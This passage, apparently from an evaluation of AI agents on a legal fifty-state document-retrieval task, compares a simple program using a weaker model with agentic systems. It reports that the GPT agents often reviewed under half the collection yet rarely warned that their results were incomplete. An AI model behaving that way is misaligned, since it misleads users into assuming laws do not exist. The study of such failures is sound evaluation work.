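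A simple program found 80.8% of the relevant documents by having a much weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document. It found almost as many as Claude Opus 5.5 and used fewer tokens. The program's method is essentially STARA's without the keyword filter. The two GPT agents relied mostly on text patterns and often reviewed less than half of the collection, but rarely warned that their results might be incomplete. In a fifty-state survey, if the agents missed a state's law, a reader would assume that the state had no such law.
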